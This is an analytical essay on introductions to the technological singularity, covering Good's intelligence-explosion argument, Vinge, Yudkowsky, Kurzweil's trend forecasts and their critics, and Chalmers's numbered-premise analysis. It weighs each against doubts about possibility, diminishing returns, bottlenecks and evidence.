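# Introductions to the technological singularity: what they argue and whether they answer sceptics

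## What the singularity is supposed to be, and four grounds for doubting it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machine intelligence makes technological change too fast or too strange for people to foresee or control. In its best-known version, the intelligence explosion, machines come to far surpass people through recursive self-improvement, in which each machine designs a better one that is in turn better at designing machines. Most accounts begin with human-level AI, which can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, and end with superintelligence, which is far better than the best human minds in practically every field.

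The idea of a singularity is older than the word. In 1951 Alan Turing, the British pioneer of computing, expected that machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" once they had begun to think. Muehlhauser (2012) reprints the remark in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early statements on the subject. The usual argument for an intelligence explosion comes from Irving John Good, a British statistician, and later introductions nearly always include his paragraph.

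### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, spent most of nearly sixty pages on memory, meaning and the way a brain might store them. The argument for an explosion takes him three sentences. Spelled out, it runs:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
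3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines could do the same in their turn (Good leaves the reader to supply the repetition), and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.
5. Human intelligence would fall far behind.
6. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

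The opening steps are hard to fault. If people managed to design the first such machine, and it is a far better designer than they are, it is reasonable to expect it to produce a better design than theirs. But with the word "unquestionably", Good passes over nearly everything a sceptic will question, including how much better the next machine will be, how long it will take to design, and whether each improvement will be harder to find than the last. Suppose that the first machine designs a successor 10 per cent more able, the successor manages a 5 per cent improvement, the next 2.5 per cent, and so on for ever, with each gain half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, as Good requires, but none is ever more than about 21 per cent more able than the first.

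Good had been using such adverbs for some years. In Good (1959), *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, he writes that the explosion will "clearly occur" once a machine is good enough to design a better one. "Unquestionably" first appears in Good (1962), *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, where he qualifies the claim more than the adverb suggests. He explains in a note that an "explosive" development is one far faster than any science has ever seen, which is a much weaker claim than growth without limit. He also allows that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, which would leave people with machines that are "merely fantastically useful", though he thinks it more likely than not that no ceiling exists. An editor of the volume added that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time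 to solve them.

The argument also assumes that the price of further intelligence doesn't rise steeply once a machine matches people. In 1962 Good thought the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a machine with a baby's latent intelligence would cost many times more, but that adding a small percentage to that price would buy the baby Newton's. B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as clever as a man when human brains are easier to make by the usual method. Good replied in 1965 that double the money would probably buy ultraintelligence. If he was right, machines would match people only briefly before surpassing them. If the price of each further step rises steeply instead, the argument fails at about human level, where rapid improvement was supposed to begin.

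Good did not present his paragraph as a proof, though a book extract on the technology site Gizmodo calls it a "simple and elegant proof". He wrote that his conclusions were "primarily the opinions of the writer", and that this was unavoidable in a paper on that subject at that time. One conclusion was that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not be built within the twentieth century. Three years earlier, he had guessed that it would happen in 1978.

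*Machine Learning Futures 6* (2016), a blog post on the future of machine intelligence, makes a sceptical comparison with machine tools. Engineers long ago began to make tools that make other tools, and the manufactured tools were more precise than anything made by hand. Lathes and milling machines went through a "singularity" of their own, and nobody had to be afraid of it. The comparison shows that a loop of improvement can run for generations without accelerating out of control, so a proof of the singularity has to show more than that such a loop exists. It does not refute Good, because a lathe has no part in designing the next lathe, whereas his machines would design their successors.

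### The word and its three meanings

Good did not call this a singularity. The mathematician John von Neumann had used the word in the 1950s, in a conversation that his colleague Stanislaw Ulam later reported, for a point in history beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, made the name common with an essay written for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after. He saw four routes: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He added that he would be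 surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge's case has three separate strands. He bases his predicted date on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He takes the idea of a runaway growth in machine intelligence from Good, whom he quotes at length. The name "singularity" expresses a third idea, that past this point "our models must be discarded" and nobody can say what follows. The hardware trend, even if convincing, gives no reason by itself to believe in the runaway.

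Yudkowsky (2007) distinguishes three schools of thought about the singularity, each with a modest core claim and a strong one. Yudkowsky is the founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and an advocate of the intelligence explosion view.

Accelerating change is the claim that technological progress speeds up further progress, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong form of the claim is that change follows smooth curves, which can be extended to predict fairly precisely when artificial intelligence will arrive. Yudkowsky names Ray Kurzweil as its advocate.

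Vinge's event horizon thesis is that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, and that the future will become different in kind once technology improves on those brains. In its strong form, the thesis is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because anyone who knew what a superhuman mind would do would have to be at least as clever.

The intelligence explosion is Good's thesis that cleverer minds are better at making cleverer minds. In the strong form, the process resembles a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement triggering, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is only 0.9, one improvement leads to 0.9 of another, then 0.81, and so on, and the process dies out after the equivalent of ten improvements in all. At 1.1, it grows until it reaches a physical limit.

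According to Yudkowsky, the three core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, extending today's hardware curve to 2099, past the arrival of machines smarter than people, contradicts the strong event horizon claim because it makes a prediction about that period at all. It also contradicts the strong explosion claim because it assumes that progress will keep its old pace after much faster minds have taken over the work.

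Each claim also needs different evidence. Fifty years of steadily improving chips are evidence of accelerating change, but people designed those chips, so they aren't evidence of what happens when machines do the designing. The event horizon requires only one mind that people cannot follow, even if that mind never improves itself. An explosion could come after decades of stagnation if someone then found the right design. The distinction still matters. When Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the world was now in the singularity, he also described a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point, which is a claim about accelerating change.

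### Two kinds of fast growth

Vinge wrote of an "exponential runaway", and also of progress that creates still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". Strictly, these phrases describe different kinds of growth. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, whereas in hyperbolic growth each doubling takes less time than the last by a steady factor, so the formula reaches infinity at a finite date.

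Suppose a measure of ability doubles in the first twelve months. If it grows exponentially, every later doubling also takes 12 months. If each doubling instead takes half as long as the one before, the doublings take 12, 6, 3 months and so on, and their total stays below 24 months however many there are.

| Ability reached | Months elapsed, steady doublings | Months elapsed, halving doublings |
|---|---|---|
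| 2 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 24 | 18 |
| 8 | 36 | 21 |
| 16 | 48 | 22.5 |
| 1,024 | 120 | 23.98 |

With t in months, the steady series follows 2^(t/12), which is finite at every date. The other follows 24/(24 − t), which has no value at month 24. A quantity twice as large grows twice as fast under the exponential rule and four times as fast under the hyperbolic rule. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the hyperbolic formula has to fail before month 24, when growth reaches physical limits or materials or money run out. The two curves are close together for the first year, so a short run of data may not be enough to distinguish them.

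Introductions to the subject have long used the hyperbolic series. In *Singularitarian FAQ*, an early guide, the advocate Worley imagines an AI that designs a processor twice as fast as its own, moves onto it, designs the next doubling in half the time, and continues until technology progresses "infinitely fast". The design time halves only if every new processor needs the same amount of thinking. If the first design takes 12 months and each later one needs twice as much thinking as the last, every doubling takes 12 months and growth is exponential. If each needs three times as much, the doublings take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows even though the machines doing the work keep getting faster.

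Manufacture matters too. Suppose that nine of the first twelve months go on design and three on making the chip, and that faster thinking shortens only the design. The doublings then take 12, 7.5 and 5.25 months and can never take less than three. That is still very fast, but it is exponential growth in the end, with no final date. (Worley brings in nanotechnology to help at this point.)

### Four doubts

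The objections to a singularity are many, and most of them are forms of four doubts.

One ground for doubt is that machines may never be able to match people at all. Vinge already acknowledged the arguments of the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle against machine minds, and granted that if they were right there might never be a singularity. A commentator in GBH's *The Ethics of the Singularity* (2015) said that nobody had yet made a system that was even a little bit intelligent. That remark has dated because it was about the machines of its day, including Apple's Siri, whereas Searle's argument would apply to any program.

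Another ground is diminishing returns, where each further unit of research effort yields a smaller gain than the one before. A sceptic may accept machines as clever as people, or cleverer, and still expect each improvement to take more research effort than the last one added. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but Yudkowsky himself came to treat Good's paragraph as a question about the returns on reinvested intelligence, in a long paper whose closing chapter has "An Open Problem" in its heading.

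One ground for doubt is that experiments, computing hardware or data will be a bottleneck, an input whose scarcity limits progress however much thinking is available. Bottlenecks are easy to confuse with diminishing returns, but the remedy is different, because greater intelligence doesn't help a machine that is waiting for a factory to be built. Authors sympathetic to the idea of a singularity take this doubt seriously. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* says that improving software involves the shortest delays, from training new models, and that producing chips involves the longest, because somebody has to build the plants.

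The last doubt is whether the evidence supports the claim. Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, so the case rests on definitions, analogies, trends and models, and earlier forecasts have fared badly. Both of Good's dates passed without an ultraintelligent machine. Vinge reports that the writer Charles Platt pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for thirty years. In *Introduction to the Technological Singularity*, Armstrong (2017) finds that expert predictions about AI have a poor record and that people use the word "singularity" in varying and ambiguous ways, though he also thinks there are strong arguments that an AI comparable to people could become extremely powerful.

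Vinge deserves some credit for describing what we would see if the singularity were not going to happen. At a 1992 workshop, most participants put computers ten to forty years behind the brain in raw power, but a minority thought the brain might be as much as ten billion times more powerful. If the minority was right, he wrote, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people would not be able to automate the increasingly complex work of design.

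A reader can hold any one of the four doubts without the others. *The Singularity* (2012), an overview on a philosophy blog, puts the chance of AI beyond the human level at about 0.75 but declines to estimate the chance of an intelligence explosion, which would also require self-amplifying capacities and no limits on intelligence or resources. Doubts about possibility, returns or bottlenecks are reasons to think an explosion will not happen. The doubt about evidence is that nobody is entitled to be confident, which is compatible with an explosion happening next year. The discussion below assesses each introduction by which of the four doubts it answers and how.

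Introductions to the singularity are aimed at different readers. Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, wrote for the general public and gave dates, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. The philosopher David Chalmers restated Good's paragraph as numbered premises that other philosophers could dispute one at a time. The Singularity Institute, which campaigned for research on the subject, answered newcomers' questions, as did bloggers. One blog piece, the *Superintelligence FAQ*, explains fast and slow transitions through imagined timelines. More recently, economists have turned the argument into growth models, and AI companies have published measurements of their own systems doing AI research. The companies are well placed to make these measurements, but they also have an interest in how people interpret them. Sceptics have written introductions as well.

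An introduction's intended readers affect which doubts it answers. Worley wrote for people who already knew the ideas of transhumanism, the movement that hopes to improve human beings through technology, and told everyone else to read about them first. His story of the ever-faster processors therefore starts with a generally intelligent AI that already exists, and he never addresses the doubt about whether such an AI is possible.

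## Kurzweil's The Singularity Is Near: the argument from long-run trends

Ray Kurzweil bases his case for the singularity on graphs of past trends, whereas Good began with a definition. He argues that technology has improved exponentially for as long as anyone can measure it and that, on this trend, it will surpass the human brain within a few decades. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defines the singularity as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* notes that this is vaguer than the older meaning, the arrival of a superhuman machine.

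Machines that redesign themselves play a modest part in the book. Kurzweil expects that people will eventually be too slow to keep progress accelerating, and that these machines will then take over and continue the trend. Yudkowsky complained that Kurzweil gives self-improving AI no role except to maintain a trend he has already projected.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil had already set out the principle behind the graphs in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He argued that evolution uses the results of one stage to build the next. DNA made brains possible, brains made tools possible, and engineers use each generation of computers to design the following one. Better tools speed up progress, so progress is exponential. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on improving it, which raises the rate of exponential growth itself. Each method, or "paradigm",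 eventually reaches its limits, and growth resumes when engineers change to another.

Kurzweil's best evidence is a plot of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, showing how much computing speed $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. The machines belong to five successive technologies: the mechanical devices of the 1890 US census, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Steady exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but Kurzweil's points curved upwards. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. Kurzweil treated Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors on a chip, as only the fifth of these paradigms. He expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional molecular circuits to replace it.

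He also makes a broader claim, that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. He concludes that the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. That figure counts each decade at the rate it reaches by its end, and adding up the progress continuously gives closer to 15,000. But progress in general has no unit. Kurzweil measures it by the time between major milestones, which someone has to choose.

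The book plots how long ago each milestone happened, from the origin of life to the personal computer, against how long the next one took to arrive. With both scales logarithmic, the points lie close to a straight line. Kurzweil anticipates the objection that he picked events to fit, so he combines fifteen lists from *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the astronomer Carl Sagan and others. The physicist Theodore Modis grouped events from such lists into 28 clusters and found the same straight-line pattern.

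But the line is partly a result of how the graph is made. The wait between two past events can't be longer than the time since the earlier one, so only a short wait can follow a recent event. Life is roughly four billion years old, and on Kurzweil's figures cells took two billion years to follow it. The personal computer was about thirty years old when he wrote, and the web had followed it after fourteen. In both cases the wait is about half the age. Anyone who lists recent events in more detail than remote ones will get a similar graph, with events crowded towards the year it was drawn. Combining lists averages out each compiler's quirks, but not a bias they all share. The computing curve is much better evidence because it plots a measured quantity.

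### From computing power to 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil (2005), in *A singularity q + a*, a set of questions and answers published alongside the book, goes from the curve to the dates as follows:

1. Matching the function of every region of the human brain takes about 10^16 calculations per second, although some estimates are a hundred times lower.
2. Supercomputers managed 10^14 in 2005. They would reach 10^16 around 2010, and by about 2020 that much computing would cost $1,000.
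3. The resolution of brain scanning doubles roughly every year. By the mid-2020s scientists would have effective models of the whole brain, and these would supply the methods of human intelligence.
4. With the hardware and the software both in hand, machines would match human intelligence by the end of the 2020s. Kurzweil's test is Turing's, in which judges who converse by text cannot distinguish the machine from a person, and his year is 2029.
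5. Such machines would also have the advantages of computers. They could copy skills to one another, they would send signals at least three million times faster than a brain does, and they could revise their own design.
6. In 2045 people would create nonbiological intelligence a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. Kurzweil sets the singularity at that year.

The hardware part of Kurzweil's argument is more robust than it looks, because even a large error in his estimate of the brain's computing power would shift his date only moderately. If the brain needs a hundred times more computing than he thought, yearly doublings make up the difference in less than seven years, and they make up a factor of a million in about twenty. The software part is less robust, because although scanners may double their resolution every year, nobody knows how many doublings it takes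 to understand how a brain thinks.

The last step is the weakest. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, asks in its critical summary *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* why the singularity should arrive when hardware reaches a billion times present human intelligence. The figure might serve as an upper limit, meaning that something disruptive should have happened by then. But Kurzweil expects machines to match people by 2029, and it is unclear why the events of the early 2030s would not be disruptive enough to count.

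Yearly doublings also fail to reach Kurzweil's factor of a billion by 2045. If $1,000 buys one brain's worth of computing in 2020, it buys about 34 million brains' worth in 2045. A trillion dollars, roughly the computer industry's annual revenue when Kurzweil wrote, would then buy about five million times the capacity of all the people alive in 2005. To reach a billion times that capacity by 2045, he needs more spending or ever-shorter doubling times. With yearly doublings and the same spending, computing would reach that level in about 2053.

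### What the 2024 book kept and changed

Kurzweil keeps both dates, 2029 and 2045, in his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*. PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045* reports that he also stood by 2029 in an interview about the book. He now describes the singularity more plainly as a merger. He predicts that people will connect the upper layers of the brain to computers in the cloud in the 2030s, and that by 2045 this will have extended their minds "many millions-fold". A critical chapter, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), quotes him as promising a billionfold gain from the same merger by the same year. If the predicted gain can change by a factor of hundreds while the date stays the same, AI Impacts was right to question what determines the date.

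Kurzweil reports that, after inflation, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as it had when the earlier book appeared, and concludes that "we have kept on schedule". His own figures don't quite support him, because they imply that the doubling time has lengthened, while his 2001 law had it shortening. A factor of 11,200 is between thirteen and fourteen doublings in about eighteen years, or one every sixteen months, which is the doubling time the new book gives. One doubling a year would have produced a factor of more than 260,000. The two books may not measure computing in quite the same way, however, and growth of 11,200 times is remarkable by any ordinary standard.

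Other parts of the timetable have slipped more visibly. In 2005 Kurzweil expected nanotechnology, the engineering of matter molecule by molecule, to mature in the 2020s and provide table-top machines that could make almost anything. In 2024 he moved that date to the 2030s. He had also expected biotechnology to overcome most major diseases in the 2010s. He still predicts the singularity for 2045, even though technologies he relied on to bring it about are running about a decade late.

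### What an exponential curve can show

In 2018 Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist and self-described sceptic, began a series of posts with Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*. He points out that exponential growth never produces a literal singularity, and he knows of no theoretical reason to expect one. He adds that "virtually nothing in the natural or human world" grows faster than exponentially.

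The addition goes too far. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied in the comments that almost every measure of human output has grown faster than exponentially over the long run. Population once grew at 0.001 per cent a year, and later at 0.01, 0.1 and 1 per cent. Christiano agreed that growth rates cannot rise for ever, but he thought the important question was whether they could reach 10 or 100 per cent a year, which most people would be willing to call a singularity.

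Felten's main point is correct, but Kurzweil had already conceded it. The 2005 book describes the growth rates as extreme but finite. Even its "double" exponential growth, in which the rate of growth itself grows exponentially, has a finite value at every date. The writer Kevin Kelly criticised the book in his essay "The Singularity Is Always Near". Kurzweil (2006) explained in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* that his metaphor was the event horizon of a black hole. Densities there are finite, but an outside observer still has difficulty seeing past it.

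The event-horizon comparison justifies the word "singularity" but weakens the argument, because an event horizon in history has to be at a particular point, and a steady exponential has no special point. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that progress was reaching the "knee of the curve", where growth turns explosive, and in 2024 that the steep part had begun in the early 2020s. But the knee comes from the scale of the graph. On an ordinary scale, any ten doublings look flat for most of the line and then shoot up, so someone who plotted the ten doublings before 1970 would have found a knee in the late 1960s. If something special happens in 2045, the reason has to be what machines can do by then, not the shape of the curve.

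A trend may also flatten. Growth towards a ceiling follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first. Modis, whose milestones Kurzweil had borrowed, interprets the acceleration as the early part of such a curve. The two kinds of growth are very hard to distinguish in advance. A quantity that starts at 1 and keeps doubling reaches 32 after five doublings, while one that follows an S-curve from 1 towards a ceiling of 1,000 reaches 31 in the same time. After ten doublings the figures are 1,024 and 506, and after fifteen they are 32,768 and 970.

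Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but he claims that a new one takes over as the old one levels off. The record from relays to integrated circuits is good evidence that this can happen. However, it contains only four such transitions, and no principle guarantees another. The law is a generalisation from past cases, and *Machines of Loving Grace* is right to single out his use of it as proof that the singularity is inevitable.

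### The complexity brake

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves attacked the software half of Kurzweil's argument in "The Singularity Isn't Near", published in *MIT Technology Review*. As AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarises their case, they argue that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that this software can come from understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating brains, or building an equivalent from scratch. In their view, understanding the brain in detail by 2045 would take a massive acceleration of science, because neuroscientists have barely begun.

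Allen and Greaves expected progress to slow rather than accelerate, because of what they called the "complexity brake". The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as saying that the more closely neuroscientists look at neurons, the more variation they find, so the brain is "getting harder" to understand as they learn more. This applies the doubt about diminishing returns to neuroscience. *Existential risk from AI*, a page of excerpts, includes their concession that a singularity "might one day occur", though only after a very long time.

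Kurzweil (2011) replied within about a week in *Kurzweil responds*, objecting that Allen seemed not to have read the book, since he cited only the 2001 essay and did not address the arguments made in 2005. The complaint has some substance, because the book does discuss the brain's complexity. Kurzweil argues there that evolution's inventions have short descriptions, and that the genetic difference between chimpanzees and people is only a few hundred thousand bytes. He also attributes a "scientist's pessimism" to people who are too close to their own problems. In 1990, for example, biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome, and many thought fifteen years far too short for the rest, though fourteen are enough if output doubles every year.

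Neither reply fully answers the objection. A short description can be extremely hard to find, just as a short proof can be. The genome was also an unusually convenient target, because the number of letters to read was known and sequencing machines got faster every year. Allen and Greaves, however, were worried about understanding, and nobody can say what fraction of that work is done.

Both sides overestimated how much would depend on neuroscience. Nobody has produced the working models of every brain region that Kurzweil forecast for the mid-2020s, so the brake has held on that point. But language models such as GPT-4 and Gemini can write essays, turn plain instructions into computer code and pass bar exams, and their developers built them by training large networks on huge amounts of text. This approach is closest to building an equivalent from scratch, and it also owes a great deal to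 cheap computing. Hardware doesn't supply software, but with enough of it developers can train a machine to do what they don't know how to program. This is a better argument for Kurzweil's date than the one he gave in 2005.

### A sceptic about the schedule

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, read the 2005 book with more sympathy. In *The Singularity Is Far*, he agrees that technology ought to overcome disease and death if it can, and he finds nothing in the known laws of physics that rules out superintelligent machines or uploading brains to computers. But he doubts that any of this will happen before 2045, "or even 2300".

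His reasoning partly reflects a professional habit. Theorists learn to set aside a question like how to build a human-level AI and ask which easier question must be answered first. While the easier questions are still open, nobody can say much about how far away the hard one is. He also thinks Kurzweil is selective about trends, since computing has accelerated but progress in transport and energy seems to have slowed. If forced to guess "at gunpoint", he would say human-level AI will take many more centuries or millennia, though he allows for surprises.

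Yudkowsky answered in the comments that Aaronson was treating ignorance as knowledge. A problem that nobody yet knows how to solve feels very hard, and equally so whether the solution is five years or a century away. Flight looked fifty years off or impossible shortly before people flew. Yudkowsky was just as dismissive of Kurzweil's method and thought Moore's law was useless for predicting AI. His reasoning counts against Aaronson's forecast of millennia as much as Kurzweil's of 2029, although progress in language models has since made the earlier date look much more plausible.

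Aaronson also objects to the idea that people could no more understand future machines than dogs understand people. In the theory of computation, every machine above a fairly low threshold can simulate every other, only faster or slower. A mind that ran ten thousand times faster than ours would be formidable, but people could in principle still follow its history "in extreme slow motion". This objection applies more to Vinge's event horizon than to Kurzweil, who thinks people can already say meaningful things about life after the singularity.

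### The forecasting record, and 2029 as it looks in 2026

Kurzweil often cites his record as a reason to trust his dates. In 2010 he reviewed 147 predictions that he had made in the 1990s for 2009, and judged 115 entirely correct and 12 essentially correct, a score of 86 per cent. Stuart Armstrong, who has studied experts' predictions about AI, recruited volunteers to grade the predictions for 2009 and later those for 2019. Their marks were far lower than Kurzweil's, and they judged more than half of the 2019 predictions wrong.

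Much of the gap comes from how strictly the predictions are marked. If Kurzweil predicts that a device will be common, and by the due date it exists but few people own one, a generous marker would count the prediction as correct and a strict one would not. A percentage score also gives easy predictions the same weight as hard ones. A good score on portable computers would be little evidence that he is right about nanotechnology, where his dates have slipped.

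The date of 2029 has nonetheless held up better than most people expected. In the 2024 book Kurzweil recalls a 2018 survey in which AI experts put human-level machine intelligence at around 2060. The consensus forecast on the website Metaculus had hovered between the 2040s and the 2050s, but by May 2022 it had moved to 2029, and for a time it was as early as 2026. In July 2026 the site's forecasts were August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system, with 2029 between the two.

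*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports that experts surveyed that April and May expected artificial general intelligence much later. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that it exists. If it does arrive by then, the experts' median year was 2050. Superforecasters, who have an unusually good record on such questions, said 2047. Without that condition, both dates would be later.

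These forecasts are about different milestones. The institute's definition requires a system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Kurzweil's requires it to pass for human in conversation, under rules he agreed for a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. He describes these rules as much harder than the usual ones. He thinks a machine able to pass would already exceed the best people in most fields, and would have to hide its skill at arithmetic to avoid giving itself away. Someone who doubts that passing requires such broad ability could accept both 2029 for his test and 2050 for the institute's. The institute has also warned that, judging by recent benchmark results, its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress.

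### How the book fares against the four doubts

Kurzweil is most convincing when he answers sceptics who doubt that human-level machine intelligence is possible. He argues that the brain is a physical system that processes information, and that if people can learn its methods, they can put them into a machine. He spends a chapter on how they might do so, and in a long reply to critics he addresses Searle's argument and theories that the brain depends on quantum effects. None of this depends on his timetable, so Aaronson could accept it while rejecting the predicted date of 2045.

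The book is less convincing on diminishing returns than the name of the law suggests. The computing curve measures speed per dollar, not the research behind each doubling, which by Kurzweil's own account has grown enormously, from a handful of projects in the 1940s to the research budgets of a trillion-dollar industry. Even if the doubling time falls from three years to one, each doubling may take a thousand times as much research, so the curve is compatible with steeply diminishing returns masked by ever-larger budgets. The curve can continue if machines supply the extra effort, but Kurzweil's case then depends on Good's argument after all.

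Kurzweil argues from a thought experiment in which a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and a thousand times faster, do a millennium of work in a year and use some of it to make themselves more intelligent still. This assumes that research requires only thinking. An experiment that takes a year to run would still take these scientists a year, which would feel to them like a thousand. Kurzweil answers that nanotechnology would remove most of the waiting, because its factories could make anything cheaply from raw materials. His own revised dates put those factories in the future.

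Kurzweil only partly answers the doubt about evidence. He published data and named years, which is more than most writers on the subject had done, and readers will soon be able to check his prediction for 2029 against the rules of a written bet. His prediction for 2045 will be harder to check because he ties it to a multiple of human intelligence that nobody knows how to measure.

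## Chalmers's philosophical analysis: the argument in numbered premises

David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, doubted that hardware trends like Kurzweil's could show when machines will match people. He thought the right software was missing and nobody had come close to finding it. His own argument uses no graphs and gives no date more exact than "within centuries". In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), he restates Good's argument as numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

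In 2012 the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which had published the paper, ran a symposium on it with 26 contributions from philosophers, AI researchers and others. Chalmers answered them the same year in *The Singularity: A Reply*. By his count, about four contributors thought a singularity likely, about eleven were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and about seven rejected the idea. He thought only three of those seven dealt with his premises in detail.

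### The argument and its terms

Chalmers grades machines by comparing them with people. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument is then:

1. Before long, there will be AI (the equivalence premise).
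2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after (the amplification premise).
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Every line of the argument includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or an effective ban on research.

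The time limits are loose. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades, though Chalmers thinks "within years" would also be reasonable. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years of writing, and put the chance of it before 2100 at more than one half. Loose limits make the premises easier to defend but the conclusion less dramatic. If AI+ came forty years after AI, and AI++ forty years after that, every premise would be true, but few people would call an eighty-year process an explosion. To get a faster pace, Chalmers also assumes that machines beyond the human level will run on much faster hardware than brains.

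Chalmers treats speed as separate from intelligence, so a machine that does the same thinking in half the time is not more intelligent for that reason alone. A "speed explosion", as in Worley's story of ever-faster processors, could in principle happen without an intelligence explosion, and vice versa.

### Human-level AI from brains and from evolution

Chalmers supports the equivalence premise mainly with what he calls the emulation argument:

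1. The human brain is a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts interact according to laws.
2. Before long, people will be able to emulate it, simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour.
3. Such an emulation would be AI.

Every other organ of the body appears to be a machine, and scientists keep getting better at simulating biological machines. Philosophers had attacked each step. Penrose and Hubert Dreyfus argued that no computer could emulate human thought. Chalmers answers that an artificial mind need not be an ordinary computer. For example, if the brain relies on special quantum processes, as Penrose thinks, engineers could build a device that relies on them too.

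Searle and Ned Block argued that an emulation that behaved exactly like a person might have no mind. Chalmers measures intelligence only by behaviour in his own argument, because a machine that acted like a superintelligence would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. That is a fair reply, since the premise is about what machines will be able to do. He can't exclude the objection that a nonphysical mind acts on the brain in ways no machine could copy. He is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, but sees little evidence for this one.

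Critics in the symposium focused on how hard emulation would be. Awret (2012), the guest editor, summarises their positions in *Introduction*. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield argued that the brain does not work by computation, and that replacing neurons one at a time makes sense logically but is unhelpful in reality. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen held that a brain is inseparable from its surroundings. The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky denied that anyone can simulate the brain's physics to any desired accuracy.

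Chalmers replied that a simulation could include the chemistry of the neurons, a body and an environment, and that it wouldn't have to be exact, because a brain's own workings fluctuate from moment to moment. By his own "seat-of-the-pants estimates", simulating individual cells and their connections would take until the end of this century, the remaining structure of the brain another century, and the body and its surroundings a third. The critics give good reasons not to expect an emulated brain within a few decades, but none of them shows that three centuries would be too short.

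The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord made a more abstract objection. In the theory of computation, an ordinary computer working alone can never produce a machine of a more powerful class, so he concluded that ordinary AI could never lead to superintelligence. Chalmers refuted this by pointing out that intelligence varies enormously within a single class. If people are equivalent to ordinary computers, then mice, apes and Einstein all belong to the same class, and Bringsjord gave no reason to think that Einstein is near the top of it.

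The evolutionary argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. In their contribution, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined the difficulty that intelligence might be so improbable that it evolves on hardly any planets. Intelligent observers would still always find that evolution had succeeded on their own planet, because the planets where it failed have no observers. Its success on Earth is therefore weak evidence that producing intelligence is easy.

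Octopuses are better evidence because they evolved considerable intelligence separately from our ancestors, and people could have existed to ask the question without sharing a planet with another clever lineage. Awret reports that Shulman and Bostrom concluded that human-level intelligence is not exceedingly improbable on a planet like Earth. Chalmers was sympathetic, but he found the doubts serious enough to give evolution a secondary role and relied mainly on the emulation argument to support the premise.

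### Extendible methods

To get from AI to AI+, Chalmers introduces the idea of an "extendible method". A method of making intelligent systems is extendible if people can easily improve it to make more intelligent ones. If the first human-level AI comes from such a method, AI+ follows almost by definition, so this step of the argument depends on whether it will.

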